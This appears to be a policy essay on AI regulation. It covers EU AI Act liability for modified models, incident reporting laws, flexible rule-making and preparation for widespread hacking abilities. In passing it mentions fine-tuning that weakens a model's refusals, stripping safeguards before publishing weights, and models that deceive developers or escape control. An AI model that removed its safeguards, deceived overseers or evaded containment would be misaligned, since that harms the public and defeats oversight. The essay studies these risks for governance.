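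Even without agents, responsibility is hard to assign when several systems work together. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update that makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients may make the alarm system perform worse, because its developer tested it with the old estimates. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, and each provider can truthfully say that its product passed its assessment.

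For the warehouse vacancy, the most practical approach is to make the employer responsible for the tasks it permits the agent to do, because it can keep the agent out of the applicants' mailbox or require approval before the agent rejects anyone. The vendor should then have to provide those controls and a record of what the agent did. This division would not cover every case, but it gives each duty to a party that can carry it out.

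### Proving who caused the harm

Liability law applies after someone has been harmed, and the claimant normally has to show the cause. In an AI supply chain, the evidence is split among the model's developer, the firm that adapted it and the organisation that used it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make some of these claims easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Suppose a clinical AI assistant recommends a dangerous dose and a patient is injured. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if they refuse. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient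 shows that the defect or link is likely.

The patient can sue the assistant's manufacturer and, if the model was defective, the model's developer as the maker of a component. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts and regulators should use the same test for this as for new providers under the AI Act, so that a company that modifies a model becomes both a manufacturer and a provider, or neither. This would work reasonably well with the test they propose, but under the one-third rule almost no fine-tuning would count as a substantial modification.

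The companies will still argue about who should pay in the end. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and giving it the same requests. If only the modified version fails, the modification is probably at fault. In *SafeTune*, for example, the original model failed to refuse 13 per cent of harmful requests and the fine-tuned one 42.5 per cent. If fine-tuning only added failures and prevented none, it caused 29.5 of those 42.5 points, or about 69 per cent of the fine-tuned model's failures. Fine-tuning would then more likely than not have caused any given failure, although a court might want evidence about the particular answer. The comparison also requires the original model, which the vendor may have retired by the time the case reaches court.

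The directive doesn't help a rejected job applicant, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data but not discrimination. The applicant can use EU equality law, which requires an employer to prove that it did not discriminate once the applicant has shown facts that suggest it did. Finding those facts is difficult for someone who sees only a rejection email. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

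In the United States, people injured by a product mostly sue under state law, while federal law bans discrimination in hiring. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, tests whether that ban applies to companies that supply hiring software as well as to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers after he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

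Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to continue because employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, which could make it their agent under discrimination law. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but not the claim that the software disproportionately affected protected groups. Mobley, the plaintiff, could therefore try to prove the case with statistics on who was rejected, without finding faulty code or a biased programmer. In May 2025, the judge let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. In these early rulings, the court did not decide whether the software discriminated.

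The reasoning fits the company that turned a chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, since employers would be delegating the same task to that company. It fits the chatbot's developer less well, because employers have not asked the developer to choose their staff. An applicant might still need the developer's test results to explain a disparity. American courts can order companies to hand over such evidence, but usually only after the claim has survived a motion to dismiss. Contracts between the companies may also change who finally bears the cost, for example if the screening company has promised to cover the developer's losses.

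Liability works best when the harm is serious, the victim notices it and someone has kept records. A wrongly rejected job applicant may never suspect that the software was at fault, and after six months the employer may no longer have the logs.

### Rules for models or rules for uses

The two sets of EU rules give very different results for the same kinds of change.

| Change | Rules based on the model | Rules based on use |
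|---|---|---|
| A firm turns a chatbot into a CV screener | No new duties, because the model is unchanged | A provider's duties from December 2027 |
| Fine-tuning weakens a clinical assistant's refusals | No new duties for the modifier below the one-third line | High-risk duties from August 2028, if the assistant is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Someone removes a model's safeguards and publishes the weights for general use | No new duties for the modifier below the one-third line | Usually none, because general use is not on the high-risk list |

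Rules based on use suit the hiring screener because its danger depends on the setting. The same model can rank films without harming anyone. The employer can compare the shortlist with the applications to find out whether the screener favours one group, while the model's developer may not know that anybody uses the model for hiring. The drawback is that these rules cover many parties. National authorities have to find the companies that sell screeners and the employers that use them, and some employers may not realise that they are using a general assistant as a screener.

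Rules based on the model are simpler to enforce than rules based on its use, since a few dozen developers train the most capable models and regulators can check how much compute they used. Rules based on the model also suit dangers that hardly depend on the setting, such as help with breaking into networks, because a criminal won't register a high-risk use. But a model can pass every test its developer runs and still assess job applications badly.

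A regulator therefore needs both kinds of rule, but even together they do not cover the case in the last row of the table. The Commission could narrow this gap without changing the Act, because its own test is whether a modification significantly changes capabilities or risk, regardless of how much compute it takes. It could list a few modifications that always count, such as deliberately removing a model's refusals to help with biological weapons. Anonymous uploaders would ignore the list, but a company that sold such a model in Europe could no longer cite how little compute it had used as a defence.

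## Rules that can be revised quickly and preparation for wide access

The European Commission could publish a list of dangerous modifications without amending the AI Act, because the Act leaves such details to guidelines. Legislators can make this kind of revision easier from the start by putting broad duties in the statute and leaving the numbers, tests and procedures to documents that are quicker to change.

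### Five ways to build change into a law

| Method | Who can change what | How fast | Use for AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes and standards | Independent experts draft codes for the Commission; standards bodies write standards | No fixed time | The Code of Practice took about nine months; most AI standards are late |
| Delegated power | The Commission can change the AI Act's compute thresholds and its list of high-risk uses | Three to six months after the Commission adopts a change | No commitment to change the threshold by April 2026 |
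| Expiry date | The law lapses unless legislators renew it | On the date in the law | Utah's 2024 AI law was due to lapse in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027 |
| Scheduled review | The Commission reviews the AI Act's bans every year; Parliament and the Council can amend them | About eight months for the 2026 amendments | A ban on apps that make fake nude images, since 2 December 2026 |
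| Sandbox | A regulator and a company agree on a supervised trial | Depends on the trial | Every EU member state must have one by August 2027 |

A delegated power lets the Commission amend or add to the non-essential parts of a law, as LexisNexis explains in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The European Parliament and Council have three months to object to a change under their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, and either can extend that period by another three months. Either can also withdraw the power at any time. Most of these powers run for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

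An expiry date can force legislators to vote on whether a law still suits the technology, although they can renew it without learning much. Utah's legislators, for example, extended their law after less than a year of experience with it. An expiry date can also limit how long a ban on regulation lasts, as in the proposed three-year override of American state laws.

The yearly review covers the AI Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses. The Commission can adjust the list itself, but only Parliament and the Council can add a ban. They did so in the Omnibus, whose preamble cites the review duty and the spread of "nudification" apps. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

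In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision for a limited time before selling it. The maker of a CV screener could run it for six months at a few volunteer employers, with recruiters checking the rejected applications and the regulator seeing the results. The maker and the regulator would learn where the screener fails before it is used on thousands of applicants. But OpenAI would release about three models in that time, so the findings would be most useful if they concerned the hiring process rather than one version of the software.

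The Omnibus gave member states an extra year to open their sandboxes and allows the AI Office to run one for the whole EU. According to Uuk, national officials were still comparing their experiences with sandboxes in November 2026, at a meeting of the AI Board, which brings together the member states.

### Why the compute threshold has not moved

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk shows that regulators can be slow to use a power to revise rules quickly. In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. By April 2026, the Commission had still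 not committed to one, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

That is more than eight months without a decision, about as long as the whole Omnibus took. The three-month objection period had not started, so the delay came from deciding what to do rather than from the procedure.

The decision is hard because it isn't obvious which way to move the threshold. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes rules aimed at the most advanced models from those aimed at a fixed level of ability. If the Commission wants to supervise only the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as developers use more compute. If it wants to cover every model that can help someone attack a power grid, it should lower the threshold, because developing that ability takes less compute every year.

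For example, suppose a dangerous ability required 10^25 FLOP when negotiators settled on that threshold in 2023. If better algorithms halved the requirement every nine months, as they did for image classifiers in the decade to 2022, it would halve four times in three years. A developer could then produce the same ability with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixteenth of the threshold. Language models may improve at a different rate, but any steady improvement would move the requirement further below the threshold over time.

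The Commission could raise the threshold and use other criteria to find dangerous models below it. However, according to LexisNexis, an internal note from early 2026 prioritised reviewing the threshold and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Raising the threshold alone would reduce the number of models to supervise and make it easier to miss an efficient one such as DeepSeek-R1.

### Incident reports as evidence for revision

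Regulators need to know what is going wrong before they can decide which rules to change. The main reporting duties have different definitions of an incident.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | The AI Office, "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
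| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Usually a national authority, within 15 days at most; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from a loss of control or stolen weights, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
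| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Similar critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours; from January 2027 |

The starting dates in the second row follow from the postponement of the high-risk rules. Providers don't have to report on high-risk systems until the rules that define those systems apply, so the maker of a CV screener has no such duty before then. Under the Omnibus, a company that makes both the model and the high-risk system generally reports to the AI Office, which passes the reports to the national authority.

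California comes closest to linking incident reports to changes in its rules. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents that does not name the companies. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. The legislature would still have to make any change.

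Regulators still depend on companies' announcements to learn of many incidents that hurt nobody. In August 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there had been, a number that a well-functioning reporting system would have supplied.

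A developer may find in internal tests that an unreleased model can break into a well-defended network, but regulators usually learn this from a voluntary briefing or the launch announcement. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, though the companies still carry out these assessments themselves.

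Reports of smaller harms are even harder to collect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI's role in harm is often indirect and spread over many places. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same drafting tool, and each notices one letter a year that leaves out an allergy. Each hospital would probably correct the letter and blame chance, while an office that received all 200 reports would see a fault in the tool. Most of those letters would hurt nobody, so none of the four duties in the table would require a report. A confidential near-miss reporting system could collect these cases if staff had time to use it.

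### Who will read the reports

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems in the EU, so member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, along with a single contact point for other authorities, companies and the public. In March 2026, the Commission's list showed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026).

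The figure is accurate for March, but it counts entries on the Commission's list, not regulators that are ready to work. A country could have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, or notified it of one that had no staff. Gao still used the March count in August. In a statement about the start of enforcement that month, the European Commission said this would depend partly on member states designating their authorities properly. Some countries may have caught up since March, but the Omnibus also gives the late creation of national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

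*Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most countries gave the work to existing bodies instead of creating new ones, and that several chose their data protection authority. This saves time, and a financial regulator already understands lending, but it may have nobody who can test a language model. Every country also divides the work differently, and officials told MLex, a regulatory news service, that they saw no quick solution to the resulting coordination problems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*).

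The AI Office has more specialists than most national authorities, but the Omnibus also gave it more work. It now supervises most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority suspects one of these products of breaking the rules, it can ask the office to act. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and OpenAI would release about two models in that time. Under the Omnibus, the office is supposed to get "adequate resources", but the amount depends on the EU's normal budget process.

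Regulators also need the right kind of access. An API lets testers see how a model answers, and access to the weights also lets them test how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the Commission has drafted a procedure covering access through APIs, weights and source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* adds that the draft sets out how the Commission would choose independent experts for these evaluations. Outside experts could make up for some of the staff shortage, provided they don't depend on the developers for work.

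### Gaske's three-way conflict

Flexible rules involve a trade-off. In *Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, Gaske (2023) argues that regulation can achieve at most two of three aims: promoting innovation, reducing systemic risk and giving companies clear rules. Gaske adapted the idea from Chris Brummer and Yesha Yadav, two law professors who had applied it to financial technology.

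| Aims secured | Typical rule | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk and clear rules | A broad ban | Innovation, because the ban also stops harmless uses |
| Innovation and clear rules | A few simple, light duties | Safety, because simple duties miss many dangers |
| Innovation and lower risk | Detailed rules with many exemptions | Clarity, because companies struggle to tell what applies to them |

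Gaske thinks competition between countries and companies means few governments will give up innovation, so they have to choose between lower risk and clear rules. Gaske would choose lower risk, because so many activities depend on foundation models that one unexpected failure could disrupt all of them at once, while unclear rules do less damage.

The EU's Code of Practice mostly fits this prediction. Developers have to assess dangers before release but set their own limits on acceptable risk, which leaves room for innovation. This makes the code less clear, because two developers could set different limits for the same danger and both follow it. According to the Omnibus, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies. A developer can therefore rely on the code to show compliance, but the Commission may disagree.

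The code's two-day deadline for reporting major disruption of critical infrastructure is an exception because it serves all three aims. It is clear, it can help to limit the damage, and it is unlikely to stop anyone from developing a better model. A single rule can do this when regulators know exactly what they want companies to do. The aims conflict most where nobody yet knows how to measure safety. A duty to assess hacking risk was bound to be vague before testers had realistic networks to try models on, but it could now include a specific test. The test would need regular updates, since GPT-6.2 Astra completed the AI Security Institute's hardest network in every run.

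Gaske's argument is therefore more useful as a warning than as a law of regulation. A complicated rule also may not achieve the other two aims. For example, the one-third rule for modified models takes some effort to apply and still misses changes that use little compute but weaken safeguards.

To make up for unclear rules, Gaske proposes holding a company liable if a known and reasonably practical technique could have prevented an injury. The maker of a clinical assistant would then have a strong reason to run the public refusal tests, and its duties would grow as better tests appeared, without any change to the statute. But a court would decide what had been practical only after somebody was hurt, and small firms could struggle to keep up with what courts expect.

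### Objections to flexible rules

Companies find it hard to plan for rules that may change. The Omnibus entered into force only six days before the high-risk rules it postponed would have started. By then, companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that those betting on a delay had saved. If this happens often, companies will learn to put off preparing. Regulators can reduce the problem by changing rules on fixed dates and giving notice, although they may not be able to wait for the next date when a new danger appears.

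Flexible rules can also be easier for industry to influence. Technical details attract less public attention than a new law, and large companies can afford to keep track of them. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked the EU in 2025 to raise the "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025). Independent experts also wanted a revision, so the request wasn't necessarily wrong. But a higher threshold would save some of the group's members money, so the Commission has good reason to publish the evidence behind any change.

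Lawmakers who can revise rules quickly can loosen them as easily as tighten them. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, described the proposed Omnibus as "deregulate to accelerate" and warned that someone could miss out on a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. Raposo, by contrast, thinks the package loosened the rules too little. Both objections are about what lawmakers did rather than how quickly they did it.

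The third objection is that flexible rules move decisions away from elected legislators. This objection is fairly weak for delegated acts, because Parliament can block a change or take the power back, but it is stronger for codes. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal act, which would have involved a vote by member states. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, after considering the AI Board's opinion. This process is quicker and fits the codes' limited legal effect, but it gives elected politicians less say over the document that the largest developers follow.

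These objections are strongest for decisions about values, such as which uses of AI to ban, and weakest for measurements. Legislators could reasonably keep decisions about bans and let regulators update tests, reporting forms and compute figures.

### Preparing society for wide access

Even a law that regulators can change in three months may be too slow for an ability that spreads in about the same time. Bernardi and colleagues therefore argue that governments should also prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available. Controls on models get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they also block useful work. A model that refuses to discuss viruses, for example, also refuses students and vaccine researchers.

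Adaptation here means reducing the harm expected from an AI ability without changing who has it. A dangerous ability leads to harm in steps: someone uses it, the use succeeds, and the success causes wider damage. Society can intervene at each step. In the case of attacks on critical infrastructure, better detection and international prosecution could deter attackers. Information-sharing and AI tools that find and repair flaws could make attacks fail. Backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid would limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

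Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples and do not claim to know how well each would work. They recommend repeatedly assessing risks, choosing responses and measuring the results. This would need the same incident reports and skilled staff as flexible regulation. They also warn that knowing about a risk isn't enough, since societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking.

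Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first appearance of an ability in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner would use it to help infrastructure companies improve their security, build defensive tools with the best models and plan for recovery.

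The alternative is to prevent access indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and requiring safeguards. In Toner's analogy, bomb-makers need less uranium every year, so inspectors who could at first watch a few enrichment plants would eventually have to watch everyone who owned enough soil to extract it from. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although enriched uranium, unlike a downloaded file, is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can monitor.

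Toner doesn't oppose every restriction. Keeping a new model private for some months and forecasting an ability before it appears both lengthen the buffer. Releasing a model to hospitals and power companies first, an aim of the American executive order, also gives defenders time.

### A power company's 600 computers

About 100 days passed between Claude Mythos Preview's success on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, in April 2026, and the release of Kimi K3's weights in late July. K3 rarely succeeded, so this buffer was only for a limited form of the ability.

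Suppose that models like these can exploit a flaw in the software on a power company's 600 computers. The supplier needs 40 days to write and test a repair. The company can then update five computers a day without interrupting the electricity supply, which takes another 120 days. The full repair takes 160 days, 60 days longer than the buffer, so 300 computers still have the flaw when the model becomes downloadable.

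One way to measure the danger is to add up the days that each computer remains exposed after access widens. If *R* is the repair time, *B* the buffer and *r* the number of computers updated per day, the exposure is

*E* = *r*(*R* − *B*)² / 2

as long as the updates have begun by the time access widens and *R* is longer than *B*.

| Case | Computers left when access widens | Days until the last repair | Computer-days of exposure |
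|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 300 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Work starts 30 days late | 450 | 90 | 20,250 |
| Wide access comes 30 days later | 150 | 30 | 2,250 |
| The company updates ten computers a day | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delaying the release by 30 days cuts the exposure by three quarters, because it halves both the number of exposed computers and the time until the last repair. Starting repairs 30 days late more than doubles the exposure. Warning the company earlier therefore helps it as much as delaying the release by the same amount of time, which is a strong argument for telling defenders quickly what a new model can do. Keeping test results secret can use up the buffer before defenders know it has begun.

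These figures are invented, and a real company would have to deal with many flaws at once. AI is already finding flaws faster than software maintainers can repair them, so *R* may be much longer than 160 days. The buffer may also be longer, since other estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking. This company would finish in time with a buffer of a little over five months.

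### When the buffer is too short

A company that can't finish in time can still choose what to repair first. If 100 of the 600 computers are reachable from the internet, it could update those by day 60, 20 days after receiving the repair. The other 500 would be harder to reach, though an intruder who got in some other way could still use the flaw. The company could also disconnect less important machines, limit which computers can connect to each other and watch the rest more closely.

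The network operator then has to prepare for a successful attack. It could keep offline copies of its data, practise running the network by hand and agree with hospitals on who gets power first. These measures don't make repairs faster, but they can reduce a power outage from a week to a few hours. They also protect against storms and ordinary faults, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

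A small water company did nothing to create the danger and may have no security staff to do this work, while the developer that released the model bears none of the cost. Governments could fund the work at organisations whose failure would hurt many people, and ask developers to give those organisations early access to defensive tools. Without such help, the buffer would mainly benefit large companies that can act on a warning.

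A buffer can also disappear without a new release. Toner warns that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. This is a realistic possibility because fine-tuning and scaffolding can improve existing models. For biological weapons, a buffer of a few months would be far too short, since defenders may need years to develop a vaccine and build the capacity to produce it. That makes it easier to justify stronger limits on access and measures that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as stocks of protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

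Toner's argument covers people misusing AI, not models escaping human control. The break-in at Hugging Face happened before the public had access to the models involved. In such a case there is no buffer, and protection depends on how well the developer contains its own models.
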